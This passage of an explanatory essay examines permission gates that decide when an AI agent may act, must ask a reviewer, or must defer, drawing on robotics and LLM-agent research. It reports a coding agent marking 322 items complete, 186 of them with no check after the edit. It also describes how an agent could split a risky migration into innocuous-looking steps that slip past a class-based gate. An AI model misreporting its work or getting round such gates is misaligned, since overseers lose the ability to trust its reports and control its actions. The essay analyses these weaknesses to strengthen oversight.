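In Varshney and colleagues' results, one network ranked queries well but gave bad probabilities. For Claude Opus 4.6, two of the text-based networks ranked queries almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.823 and 0.812, but had Brier scores of 0.103 and 0.239. The Brier score is the mean squared error of a predicted probability, so lower is better, and answering "50%" to every query would score 0.25. The second network's probabilities were therefore nearly useless to a gate with a fixed limit.

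That network was also a poor router, scoring 5.9 points below the best single model on the mixed set. This was probably because it had a separate predictor for each model, and the predictors' errors differed and so didn't cancel out. A team can correct such probabilities on familiar tasks by comparing them with recorded outcomes, but it has no outcomes to compare them with for a new kind of task.

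### When one of the options is a person

A router must also send every query to some model, even if every model will fail. In Varshney and colleagues' mixed set, all nine models failed on 12.8% of the queries, so better routing would not have helped with those.

*Learning to defer* adds a person to the options. The rule compares the agent's chance of failure on a task with the person's, and it includes the cost of the person's time. Let *p*_a and *p*_h be the chances that the agent and the person fail, *F* the cost of a failure, and *h* the cost of having the person do the task. If the cost of running the agent is negligible, the team should refer the task when

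*p*_a *F* > *p*_h *F* + *h*, which is the same as *p*_a − *p*_h > *h*/*F*.

Suppose an engineer needs half an hour for a configuration change, and a failed change takes 10 hours to repair. Then *h*/*F* is 5%. If the engineer fails 2% of the time, the team should refer the change to the engineer when the agent's failure rate exceeds 7%. The agent's observed rate is 6.7%, just below that limit, but 30 runs are too few to show whether its true rate is also below it.

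A migration might take the engineer 4 hours, and a failed one might take 400 hours to fix. The ratio is then 1%, and with the same 2% failure rate for the engineer, the limit on the agent's failure rate is 3%. The weighted average of 5% from the Family Adaptation example is above that limit, so the migration would go to the engineer. By the rule of three, the team would need about 100 migrations without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate was below 3%.

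An error that affects every model's estimate equally cancels out when the choice is only among models, but not when a person is also an option. If the team believes that model A fails 2% of migrations when it actually fails 60%, the team still picks the right model but should have given the task to the engineer.

There is an exception when the engineers' time is fixed. Suppose they can take only 20 of the next 100 tasks, and every task would do the same harm if done wrong and take the same effort to do by hand. The team should then refer the 20 tasks with the largest values of *p*_a − *p*_h. This requires only a good ranking, so the probabilities can be inaccurate. But the tasks left to the agent may still be too risky.

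The rule is harder to learn than an ordinary router because learning it requires data on how both the agent and the person would have done on the same tasks. RouterBench and SPROUT include results for every model on every query. The team's log has results for only one agent, and the team's engineers didn't repeat the 600 tasks by hand.

Using the gate also makes the log less balanced. Once the gate sends all migrations to an engineer, the team stops seeing how the agent does on them. If the gate is too strict, the team won't get the evidence it needs to correct it. The team could avoid this by having the agent attempt some of these tasks on a copy of the system while an engineer does the real work.

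Li suggests two warning signs that could trigger a referral in the meantime: an unusually large distance to the *k*-th neighbour, which is the neighbour score used to detect unfamiliar tasks, and disagreement among the neighbours' outcomes. The second sign would rarely help the invented team, because its record contains so few failures.

Some systems use a *cascade*, in which a cheap model answers first and the query goes to a stronger model if the answer fails a quality check. The last step could be to send the query to a person. A cascade avoids having to predict success from the request alone, but it requires a check that can detect bad results and a first attempt that does no harm.

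## How is an estimate of similarity turned into permission?

The deferral rule hands a whole task to a person. Often the person does less than that, for example when an engineer reads the agent's plan for a migration and approves or rejects it. A permission gate that can ask for such a review has five parts:

1. *Task representation.* The gate turns the request into something it can compare with the record, such as a class, a list of features or an embedding.
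2. *Estimate of failure.* It uses the record to estimate how likely the agent is to fail.
3. *Threshold.* It compares the estimate with the highest chance of failure the team will accept for this task.
4. *Action.* It permits the task, asks a person first, or refuses.
5. *Log and update.* It records the estimate, the decision and the outcome, so that the team can correct the other parts.

Similarity to earlier tasks matters only for the first two, and the record may contain nothing about the harm that determines the threshold.

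### When does a review pay for itself?

As in the deferral rule, let *p* be the agent's chance of failure and *F* the cost of a failure, and let *c* be the cost of a review. If the agent acts alone, the average loss is *pF*. If the reviewer catches every failure before it does harm, asking costs *c*. The gate should therefore permit the task when

*pF* < *c*, which is the same as *p* < *c*/*F*.

Suppose the invented team's agent receives two requests for configuration changes, both equally similar to the 30 in the record. One changes how much detail a test server logs, and the other changes who can read the customer database.

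| | Logging on a test server | Access to customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated failure rate | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Cost of a failure | 10 minutes | 40 hours |
| Average loss without review | 0.7 minutes | 160 minutes |
| Cost of a review | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Highest acceptable failure rate | 50% | 0.2% |
| Decision | Permit | Ask |

Both decisions stay the same anywhere in the estimate's confidence interval, from 0.8% to 22%. A better measure of similarity would be more useful for a change whose failure would waste two hours, because the limit is then about 4%, which lies inside the interval.

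The record sets no limit on *p* for a migration, so the rule permits the task only if *F* is smaller than *c*, meaning that even certain failure would cost less than a review. That may hold for a trial on a disposable copy of the database, but it won't hold for the live one.

Reviewers also miss failures. If they miss a share *m* of them, the expected loss from asking is *c* + *pmF*, and the gate should permit the task when *p*(1 − *m*)*F* < *c*. For the access change, a reviewer who misses half of all failures raises the limit from 0.2% to 0.4%. The rule becomes more permissive because the review is less useful, even though the task is just as dangerous. Asking now takes 5 minutes and loses an average of 80 more to missed failures, so if the change is worth only an hour to the team, the agent should refuse it.

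Two systems at the oil company ExxonMobil show the same reasoning without a formula. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate what a system can do and what it may do on separate scales from 1 to 5. One system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, has a capability of 4 but a permission level of 3. A person approves its consequential repairs because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The second system, which advises engineers on oil wells, has a capability of 3 and a permission level of 2. It may only give advice, partly because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. Permission depends on whether the risk is acceptable, which the company judges using its existing risk questionnaires.

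### Twenty familiar steps

A task can also be risky even when every part of it is familiar. Suppose a migration consists of 20 commands, and the agent has issued each of them hundreds of times with a failure rate of 1%. If the commands fail independently and any failure ruins the migration, the chance of success is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For a 99% chance of success overall, each command would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

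The migration can fail much more often than a single step even if the steps don't fail independently. Its failure rate ranges from 1%, if all the steps fail together, to 20%, if no two ever do. If the steps fail independently, the rate is 18%, close to the maximum.

A gate that checks one command at a time will miss this. If a spoiled migration wastes 200 minutes, each command carries an average loss of 2 minutes. That is less than the 5 minutes a review takes, so the gate permits all 20 commands. The average loss for the whole migration is about 36 minutes, so a single review of the plan would have been well worth the time.

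Checks between steps help if the agent can repair the failures they catch. If they catch nine failures in ten and the agent repairs those, the failure rate per step drops to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing the migration rises to 98%. Keeping tasks short also helps. In the data-repair system that Zheng and colleagues describe, each component typically reasons through only three or four steps, because language models are less reliable over longer chains. At a 1% failure rate per step, a four-step task succeeds 96% of the time.

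### Robots that learn how much supervision they need

Robotics researchers have worked out in detail how a gate can learn from its supervisor. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, define a *competence-aware system* as one that plans what to do and how much human involvement to use at the same time. It combines three models:

- The *domain model* describes the robot's surroundings as a set of states, the actions available in them, the cost of each action and the probabilities of where it leads. The aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost.
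- The *autonomy model* lists the levels of autonomy and specifies which of them the robot may use for each action in each state. This list of permissions is the *autonomy profile*, written κ.
- The *human feedback model* contains the robot's estimates of how the person will respond, what the person's time costs, and what happens when the person takes over.

The main version has four levels.

| Level | What happens | Possible feedback |
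|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | A person performs the action | None |
| 1, verified | The robot asks before acting | Approval or disapproval |
| 2, supervised | The robot acts while a person watches | Override or no signal |
| 3, unsupervised | The robot acts alone | None |

The planner pairs each state with the level the robot has just used, and each action with the level it will use next. "Open the door after asking" and "open the door alone" are therefore different actions with different costs and consequences. At level 1, the robot acts if the person approves and stays where it is if the person disapproves. At level 2, if the person overrides the robot, the person's action determines what happens next. The planner then searches for the lowest-cost plan that reaches the goal, considering only plans that κ allows.

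In an invented example, a person's time to open a door counts as 10 units of burden, asking for approval counts as 2, and the robot's own effort counts as 0. If the person approves with probability *a*, asking creates an average burden of 2 + 10(1 − *a*), because the person has to open the door after a refusal. This is less than the burden of handing over the door at once when *a* is above 20%. The robot has to learn *a* for each kind of door.

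The robot can do so only by trying levels of autonomy it hasn't used, which could be dangerous. To limit this risk, Basich and colleagues propose *gated exploration*. The robot considers levels adjacent to its current one and is more likely to pick those it expects to be less burdensome. If its autonomy profile, κ, doesn't yet allow a level, the robot must get a person's permission before trying it. Basich and colleagues recommend that the starting profile set tight limits where a failure would be serious and looser ones elsewhere.

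### What the robot converges to

The paper proves that such a system eventually uses the cheapest level of autonomy in every state, whatever it first believed about the person's responses. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The person nearly always gives the same answer to the same question.
- The answers depend only on the current situation, and the person's standards don't change over time.
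- Every combination of state, level and action keeps recurring, and the robot's estimates of the feedback settle down.
- The robot can get from its starting level to the best one through levels that the person is willing to allow.

With enough feedback, further answers stop changing the robot's choice of level. Exploration always has some chance of reaching the best level, so the robot eventually finds it. The theorem gives no limit on how many approvals this takes.

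The "best" level here is the system's *competence*, which the paper defines as the lowest-cost level given the person's true pattern of feedback. Competence therefore depends on both the robot and the person. If a supervisor wrongly believes that the robot can't open a door, the robot's competence at that door is low. The definition doesn't protect against a supervisor who wrongly believes the robot can do something, because the system learns what its supervisor approves and assumes that its own model of what happens after approval is correct. If the invented team's engineers approved every migration without reading the plan, a gate built this way would learn that migrations need little supervision.

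Basich and colleagues tested the system in simulation. A delivery robot crossed a campus with pedestrian crossings and coloured doors, and the meaning of the colours differed between buildings. At first, the robot could only ask for approval or hand over control at these obstacles. On a delivery it repeated many times, it asked for approval on 45.8% of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150, it handed over control for 12.5% of its actions and did the rest alone. It had found the optimal autonomy level in nearly all the states its plan could still reach, but in only about 90% of all states, because it had stopped visiting those outside its plan.

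With a random delivery each time, the system reached about 95% of all states by episode 150 and nearly 100% by episode 450, after about 375 feedback signals. In another simulation, a car learned to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. Basich and colleagues restricted how far it could generalise from each approval, so permission to edge out when an oncoming car was far away did not apply at other distances. The car reached almost 90% with fewer than 60 signals.

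These percentages measure how often the robot chose the most efficient level, not how often it failed. The results also show that varied experience matters, because a robot that repeats one delivery can excel at it and still learn little about the rest of the campus.

### When the robot cannot see the difference

A person's answers can look random to a robot that lacks the relevant information. Suppose a robot can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and can't tell push doors from pull doors. If its supervisor correctly approves only the push doors, the robot will see no pattern in the approvals. It will still converge, but probably to a low level of autonomy for all doors.

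Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, use this apparent randomness as a signal that the robot's classes are too coarse. They call a state *indiscriminate* if, for some action, the robot can't predict any response with enough confidence. The method then works as follows:

1. Pick an indiscriminate state in which the robot has tried the action often enough, at least 30 times in the experiments.
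2. Look through the features that the sensors record but the robot doesn't yet use, and find those that correlate most strongly with the person's answers.
3. Train a new predictor of the answers with each candidate feature, and test it on feedback kept aside for the purpose.
4. Add the best feature if it improves accuracy by a set amount and doesn't make any other state indiscriminate.

In a new campus simulation, the robot at first had information only on how much traffic was at a crossing and whether a door was open. The simulated supervisor's answers also depended on visibility, the size of the door, and whether it opened by pushing or pulling, and 5% of the answers were random. The researchers also added misleading features. In one building, for example, the colour of a door always matched its size.

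With random deliveries, the improved robot learned to choose the most efficient level in nearly all states, while the original robot improved by only a few percentage points. With a fixed delivery, the original robot's share stayed below 40% even among the states it had visited, more than 40 points behind the improved robot's. But the improved robot never learned that visibility mattered, because its fixed route had only one crossing.

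The method assumes that the supervisor knows the robot well enough to stop it from attempting things it can't do, and that the sensors already record the missing feature. For the invented team, the method could separate changes to access rights from other configuration changes if engineers kept approving one and rejecting the other. But all 30 configuration changes together would only just meet the minimum. The method couldn't discover that reversibility matters until engineers had judged some irreversible tasks.

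### Trust levels for named skills

Three proposals apply similar ladders of autonomy to language-model agents. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that learns one professional's way of working. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes that a company's people and agents share one set of text files that includes each skill's trust level. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes an evidence log for coding agents and five levels of autonomy that depend on it.

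| | Weber and Taneja | Larsen and Moghaddam | Khan and K S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who draws the boundary | A person authorises each skill, but there is no rule for its limits | Whoever writes the skill's file | Left open |
| What promotes | Few and falling corrections, a quality score if available, and a person's authorisation | A person's decision | Scores that meet the level's requirements |
| What demotes | Too many corrections or unfamiliar inputs | A severe drop in performance | Scores that fall below the requirements |
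| A task that fits no class | A new skill starts with observation only | Left open | The list of levels has no rule for it |

All three schemes make it easier to lose autonomy than to gain it. In the two skill-based schemes, only a person can promote a skill, but software can demote it automatically.

Weber and Taneja give the most exact rule. They divide the agent's outputs for a skill into windows of equal size and calculate the share that needed a correction. The agent is eligible for promotion only if this share is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. Read literally, the second condition bars an agent that has never needed a correction, since its rate can't fall. The window size also matters because, by the rule of three, 50 outputs without a correction are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%, which would be far too high for changes to customer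 access.

A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja suggest occasionally planting errors to see whether the reviewer notices.

Their rule for unfamiliar inputs demotes the whole skill when a measure of out-of-distribution uncertainty passes a limit. One odd request could therefore send routine work back to human review, unless the measure covers many requests. Their pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, didn't test promotion or demotion, but it showed how an average can hide a problem with new topics. When the topics changed, the average quality score, which another language model assigned, fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step fell to 0.770.

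In Larsen and Moghaddam's scheme, an agent gains autonomy separately for each skill. At first it may only draft, then it acts with approval for every action, then with spot checks, and finally it acts freely with later audits. A sales agent could be free to judge whether a customer is promising but only allowed to draft contract terms, even in the same call. Sensitive actions such as large refunds need approval whatever the skill's level, so permission depends on potential harm as well as performance. Larsen and Moghaddam don't specify how a skill's results should normally change its level, and they list goals that match no existing skill as an unsolved problem. Their paper is a position paper, and they haven't tested the scheme.

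Khan and K S focus on whether the record can be trusted. They analysed 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. In an estimated 23.4% of the episodes with code edits, the log shows no check of the code by anyone or anything after the last edit. The agent marked 322 items as complete after editing, and 186 of them had no check between the edit and the claim. This means 42% of the claims had support, and the paper proposes requiring at least 95% before agents may run sessions that build on each other's work.

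Even that 42% is generous, because the prototype records that a check ran but not whether the code passed. The software that would enforce the levels doesn't exist yet. If the team's log of 594 successes relies partly on the agent's own claims, its failure rates may be too low even for new tasks that closely resemble the logged ones.

### Evidence can be valid but not applicable

A trust level can also become wrong while the agent and the skill stay the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that passed its evaluation under certain assumptions about how much prices move and how easily it can buy and sell. After a severe market disruption, the test results are still genuine, but they no longer describe the conditions the agent faces.

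Shajari separates these two properties. An item of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*_t)

are both true, where *X*_t is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A forged log would fail the first condition. The results from calm markets pass the first and fail the second. Evidence that passes both supports claims about the agent, and a policy turns those claims into permissions, which can never exceed a ceiling set by the person or organisation responsible. In the disrupted market, the agent might have to trade smaller amounts, ask for approval, or only make recommendations. It can regain its permissions when suitable evidence becomes available.

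The team's 450 dependency updates are valid evidence, but they don't apply to a migration on the live database. Making applicability a separate condition lets the team withhold permission without having to conclude that the agent is bad at migrations. Shajari similarly treats signals from out-of-distribution detectors as possible evidence about the agent that should not be the sole basis for a permission decision.

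Permissions can change between approval and action, so each version of the agent's permissions has a number. An order approved under version 41 may still be in a queue when the trading limit is lowered because of new evidence, creating version 42. The software that controls access to the broker then rejects the order, and the agent has to request approval again.

Shajari tested a prototype in simulated trading scenarios. The tests covered refusing actions that no rule allows, reducing and restoring permissions as evidence changed, ignoring irrelevant changes, blocking outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker, and applying different permissions under different policies. The tests provide evidence that the program follows its rules in one domain, but they don't show that the rules identify the right evidence. Shajari doesn't claim that the system prevents harm in general.

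The hard part is writing the conditions for applicability, which are the circumstances in which each item of evidence counts. The software can't check a circumstance that nobody listed. If the team forgot to write that the record covers only reversible changes, the program would apply it to irreversible migrations without warning. This is again Goodman's question of which respects matter, but the team's answer is now written down, so others can find what it left out.

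### Named classes or learned distances?

The proposals based on skills or task classes rely on people to decide which tasks belong together. An embedding makes that decision by calculation.

Classes are easier to audit than distances. An engineer can read and dispute a rule like "Migrations on the live database need approval", and in Larsen and Moghaddam's scheme, the file history shows who changed a trust level and when. A distance of 0.04 from the nearest configuration change gives a reviewer much less to examine. If the team replaces its embedding model, all the distances change and the team has to set the threshold again.

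The usual objection to classes is that they are too coarse, since a single failure rate could hide a difference between changes to access rights and other configuration changes. Distances could in principle separate the two kinds, but the extra detail may not help much, because distance within a group of similar queries was a poor guide to difficulty in Torti and colleagues' RouterBench data. A more direct way to divide a class is to add a feature when reviewers' decisions seem inconsistent, as in Basich and colleagues' follow-up.

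People also disagree about which class a task belongs to. Changing a database's character encoding may take one line in a settings file but force the database to rewrite all its stored text. One engineer might call it a configuration change, for which the record has 30 runs, and another might call it a migration, for which it has none. Using a distance instead of classes avoids this sudden jump, but the team still has to choose a cutoff. The team can measure how often engineers disagree by having two of them separately classify the same 100 requests, and it can apply the stricter class wherever they differ.

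The most worrying weakness is that a description can make a task fit a trusted class. "Update the schema settings" sounds like a configuration change even if the task deletes a column. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an agent that breaks a goal into smaller tasks writes the descriptions itself, and it may split a migration into 20 edits that each belong to a trusted class. Text embeddings have the same weakness, because rewording a description changes its vector.

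The gate can reduce this risk by classifying the action itself, including the command, the system it affects and the access it needs. Larsen and Moghaddam put the trust check in ordinary program code outside the language model, at the point where an action reaches another system. But the check depends on which skill the agent is using, not on the content of the action, so a harmful command within a trusted skill would pass. Their design also lets agents revise a skill's instructions, though not its trust level, so what a trusted skill does can change.

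Shajari proposes tying each approval to the exact action, target and settings, so that changing any of them invalidates the approval. The prototype doesn't include the general form of this check. The check would stop an agent from altering an approved command, but not from splitting a migration into many separately approved commands. Shajari leaves combinations of individually permitted actions across several agents to future work.

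The team could also use both methods. The class would set the most freedom a task can have, and the distance could only reduce it. A configuration change unusually far from the 30 in the record would then need approval, even though its class normally doesn't. A migration close to those 30 would still need approval, provided the gate classifies it by its effect on the live database rather than by its wording.

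## How well have similarity-based permission gates worked?

If the invented team builds the gate that combines classes with distances, the software could follow its rules perfectly and still permit the wrong tasks. To check for this, the team has to compare the gate's decisions with the agent's actual results on kinds of work missing from the record.

### What a direct test needs

Such a test has five steps:

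1. Remove a whole family of tasks from the record, such as all test repairs, and set the gate's threshold using only the remaining tasks.
2. Give the gate each removed task as it stood before the agent started, and save the decision.
3. Find out how the agent does on every one of these tasks, including those the gate would refer.
4. Have someone who doesn't know the gate's decisions check the outcomes.
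5. Count the false permits and false referrals, then repeat the test with another family.

Step 3 is easy with runs from before the gate existed, because the agent attempted every task. For later runs, the agent also has to attempt the tasks the gate referred, in a copy of the environment.

The invented team could run this test on its 600 runs today, but it would learn little about false permits because each of its three families contains only 2 failures. Three families are also too few, because tasks in one family tend to share causes of failure, so each family counts as roughly one observation of how well the gate works on new tasks. Even if the gate did well on ten held-out families, the 95% upper limit on the share of families where it does badly would be about 26%.

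The gate should also beat simple rules, such as always asking, always permitting, and asking about the same number of tasks chosen at random. A gate based on the agent's overall success rate treats all tasks alike, so it either always asks or always permits.

### Twenty failures in a thousand tasks

Suppose the agent would fail 20 of the next 1,000 tasks, and a detector flags 90% of the failures and 10% of the successes. It flags 18 of the 20 failures and 98 of the 980 successes, so the gate refers 116 tasks and makes 2 false permits.

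| Rule | Referrals | Warranted referrals | False permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always permit | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Refer 116 tasks at random | 116 | about 2 | about 18 |
| Use the detector | 116 | 18 | 2 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |

Only 16% of the detector's referrals are warranted, but that may be acceptable if reviews are quick. Suppose a review takes 5 minutes and always catches a failure. Compared with always permitting, the detector adds 580 minutes of reviews and prevents 18 failures, so it saves time overall if a failure loses the team more than about 32 minutes. Compared with always asking, it avoids 884 reviews, or 4,420 minutes, but lets through 2 failures, so it saves time only if a failure loses less than about 37 hours. A failure in the change to customer access rights loses 40 hours, so the team should review every task of that kind, even though the detector is very good.

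The detector is probably much better than any the team could build for unfamiliar work. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.97. The best router in Varshney and colleagues' test on an unfamiliar exam had an AUROC of 0.637. At the same rate of false referrals, a detector with that AUROC would permit about 16 of the 20 failures.

### Partial tests with language-model agents

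Several projects have run parts of the direct test. Torti and colleagues removed whole families from the record, but their routers chose between models and never withheld permission. Shajari's prototype could withhold permission, but its tests only checked that the software followed its rules and didn't measure how often those rules would let a failure through.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scientists use to have coding agents build and run large computations on shared computers. Each agent acts under its user's identity, with only that user's permissions. The system also has approval controls for actions that change something, based on the type of action and the user's privileges. Controls like these might require approval for a routine job submission but not for an unfamiliar request that only reads files.

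The evaluation consists of case studies. In one, an agent-assisted reconstruction of a black hole image failed twice and then ran without failing. According to Thareja and colleagues, the case studies show that each mechanism works as designed but not how much effort it saves. Case studies like these also can't measure how often a gate wrongly permits a task or refers one unnecessarily. So these projects don't show how well a gate based on measured similarity would work for a language-model agent.

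### A robot arm that asks for help

Robotics researchers have come closer to a direct test, with gates that use a distance to decide when a person should watch. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, built such a gate for a robot arm that learns from human demonstrations and corrections. It works throughout the task:

1. A neural network turns the camera images and the arm's position into a vector.
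2. A learned model predicts the next 10 steps. Because the future is uncertain, it makes 200 such predictions.
3. A novelty check measures how far the predicted vectors are from their nearest neighbours in the human demonstrations. If the average distance is above a threshold, the robot asks for a person.
4. If the robot passes the novelty check, a classifier estimates whether the predicted states lead to failure. The robot asks for a person if 5 of the last 10 states look like failures.

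The person then watches and takes over if necessary. The classifier learns from the moments just before past takeovers, so collecting training data doesn't require the robot to fail. A person watched the whole first round of work to collect the first examples.

The table gives the success rates in the third round, counting successes that involved help from the person. ThriftyDAgger is an earlier method that also combines novelty with an estimate of risk.

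| Task | Liu and colleagues | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100.0% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Coffee pod packing (real robot) | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real robot) | 82.9% | 70.0% |

Liu and colleagues kept the number of interventions similar for all methods, so more frequent help doesn't explain the difference. On the two simulated tasks, using the novelty check and failure classifier together led to a higher success rate than using either alone. The researchers suggest that the novelty check detects broadly unfamiliar situations, while the classifier detects small errors at critical moments.

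The other methods made errors because they measured novelty poorly. MoMaRT measures how badly a network reconstructs the camera image. It missed many failures because a part that fits into a tight hole and one that doesn't can look almost the same. ThriftyDAgger measures how much several copies of the robot's control network disagree. The copies often disagreed about when to grasp or release an object because the human demonstrations varied at those points, which caused many false alarms.

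Even the best monitor's flags often differed from those of a person who watched the whole task. The number of moments both flagged, divided by the number at least one flagged, was between 0.21 and 0.32, compared with 0.08 to 0.20 for the best rival method on each task.

These results support using novelty together with evidence of failure, but they don't show how well such a gate works on new kinds of tasks. The robot repeated the same task in every round, one person supervised each task, and mistakes were fairly easy to correct. The success rates also combine the robot's work with the person's, so they don't show how many failures the monitor missed.

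### An aircraft that stops when its camera is unreliable

When a gate withholds permission in the middle of a task, the agent needs something safe to do instead. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated drone that may lose its vision while crossing a busy road. Landing at once would put the drone in traffic, so its controller always keeps a plan for reaching safe ground without vision. The drone slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had a plan that would take it to the other side. A drone that looked for a plan only after losing its vision crash-landed on the road.

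The hypothetical team would have a similar problem if its gate stopped a migration after 12 of 20 commands, because that could leave the database partly changed. The team would need a tested way to roll back the migration from any command at which the gate might stop it.

Sinha and colleagues also set the alarm threshold to limit missed failures, whereas the conformal novelty test described earlier limits false alarms. They rank a new task among past failures instead of among familiar tasks. By the same reasoning about ranks, if the record contains *n* failures and a new failure comes from the same distribution, the chance that it scores below all the earlier ones is 1/(*n* + 1).

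A gate based on the team's 6 failures could flag every task that looks at least as unusual as the least unusual failure. Its chance of missing a new failure would then be at most 1/7, or about 14%. Lowering this limit to 5% requires at least 19 recorded failures. Neither limit applies to false alarms, whose number depends on how well the score separates failures from successes.

The guarantee also weakens when new failures differ from those used to set the threshold. The limit on the chance of a miss rises by the total variation distance between the old and new failure distributions. If migrations fail in ways unlike any failure in the record, this distance is 1 and the guarantee no longer limits the chance of a miss.

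The main experiment simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position and direction from camera images. It had learned from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, but some test runs included snow, rain or darkness. A second network reconstructed each image, and its reconstruction error was used as the novelty score. If the score exceeded the threshold, the aircraft braked to a stop.

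The researchers set the threshold using 100 runs and tested it on another 900. The share of missed perception errors stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting. A limit of 5% produced almost no false alarms. In a test with a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of the aircraft that the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed.

This is close to a direct test, because the simulator could show what would have happened after each stop. But the 100 runs used to set the threshold included the same kinds of weather as the 900 test runs. Setting the threshold without snow runs and then testing on snow, for example, would have shown how the monitor handles a new kind of problem. Failures were also probably much more common than among the invented team's tasks, which makes it easier for a large share of alarms to be correct.

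### Hard tasks and bad runs

Much of the research on predicting agents' failures is about when to stop a run, but some of its results also apply to deciding whether to allow one. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues use repeated attempts to separate a predictor's ability to recognise hard tasks from its ability to recognise runs that are going wrong.

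They give an example with two tasks from the software project Django. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs scores each attempt by its task's failure rate, 10% or 90%. Of the 100 pairs of a success and a failure, 82 contain attempts at different tasks, and the predictor ranks 81 of those correctly. Its pooled AUROC is 0.90, although it can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

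In general, if a share *w* of the pairs comes from the same agent and task,

A(pooled) = *w* · A(within) + (1 − *w*) · A(between).

In the researchers' main datasets, at most 0.07% of the pairs (*w*) came from the same combination of model and task, so raising the within-task AUROC from chance to perfect would have raised the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004. Krsteski and Meyer had shown that differences between agents can inflate a pooled AUROC, and here differences between tasks inflate a monitor's pooled AUROC.

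The largest dataset contains 80,036 runs by coding agents based on three Llama 3 models. It gave these results:

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's other attempts at the same task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Issue text and name of the code repository | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns of the run | 0.746 | 0.653 |

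The first row is an oracle of task difficulty, because it uses results that nobody has for a new task.

### Permission before a run, or a stop during it

A permission gate decides before the run, so its within-task AUROC is always 0.5. This isn't a defect, because the gate's job is to separate tasks the agent usually completes from tasks it usually fails. The oracle's 0.945 shows that agents' results differ greatly between tasks, but those differences are hard to predict without earlier attempts.

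The issue text and repository name predicted failure poorly, with an AUROC of 0.598 in the first dataset and 0.616 in a second, which contains 67,074 runs by a single agent. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, a gate with an AUROC of 0.616 that wrongly refers 10% of successes would catch about 4 of 20 failures.

Labels assigned by people predicted failures much better. LiveClawBench's designers sorted its 134 assistant tasks into three levels of difficulty, and agents failed 31%, 71% and 96% of attempts at the three levels. Difficulty level and subject area together gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, which corresponds to catching about 10 of 20 failures. This suggests the example team should ask an engineer how hard a migration is. However, benchmark designers know their tasks unusually well, and an engineer may judge a one-line request less accurately.

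Deciding to stop a run is different because it requires signs that separate a bad attempt from a good one at the same task. These signs were weak early in a run. The Automata monitor had a within-task AUROC of 0.507 after one turn, where 0.5 is chance. The EarlyEval monitor scored between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step, and probes of one model's internal activations averaged 0.509. Overall, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

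The signal became stronger later in the Llama agents' runs but stayed near chance for the stronger agent in the second dataset. Across the 17 models tested on LiveClawBench, stronger models' failures were generally harder to predict. Within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a monitor tuned on a current agent may be less useful for its successor.

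EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues then replayed recorded runs to see how an agent could solve the most tasks with a fixed number of tokens, the pieces of text that models process and companies pay for. With 500 tasks and a budget of 2 million tokens, an agent that took the tasks in turn solved 53. Ranking the tasks by cost and by another model's success rate raised this to 167. In a second set of runs, stopping unpromising attempts led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks than choosing tasks well. Adding a monitor to task selection didn't help either. The monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 for early stopping to help there.

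That range doesn't apply directly to a permission gate, because the experiment counted solved tasks and ignored damage. If a failed run can destroy customer data, even a fairly weak monitor may be worth having. But the early monitors, at 0.50 to 0.55, were barely better than stopping runs at random.

The replay also shows that a borrowed record can make results worse. The ranking worked well when both models had attempted the same 500 tasks, on which their success rates correlated at 0.86. In the second coding dataset, the borrowed success rates came from agents that used other models and another scaffold. With those rates, the policy solved 46 tasks, compared with 53 when it started with no information about success rates.

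### When an accurate alarm does harm

Predicting an agent's failure is useful only if the response improves the result. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic, a language model that interrupts an agent when the critic predicts failure. According to EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues' summary, the critic predicted failures well on recorded runs, but its interventions could lower the success rate.

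In one experiment, the agent succeeded in 18.9% of attempts without the critic, but averaged between 8.9% and 14.5% with four versions of the intervention. Each run's result is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each run probably covered only about 30 tasks, and the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

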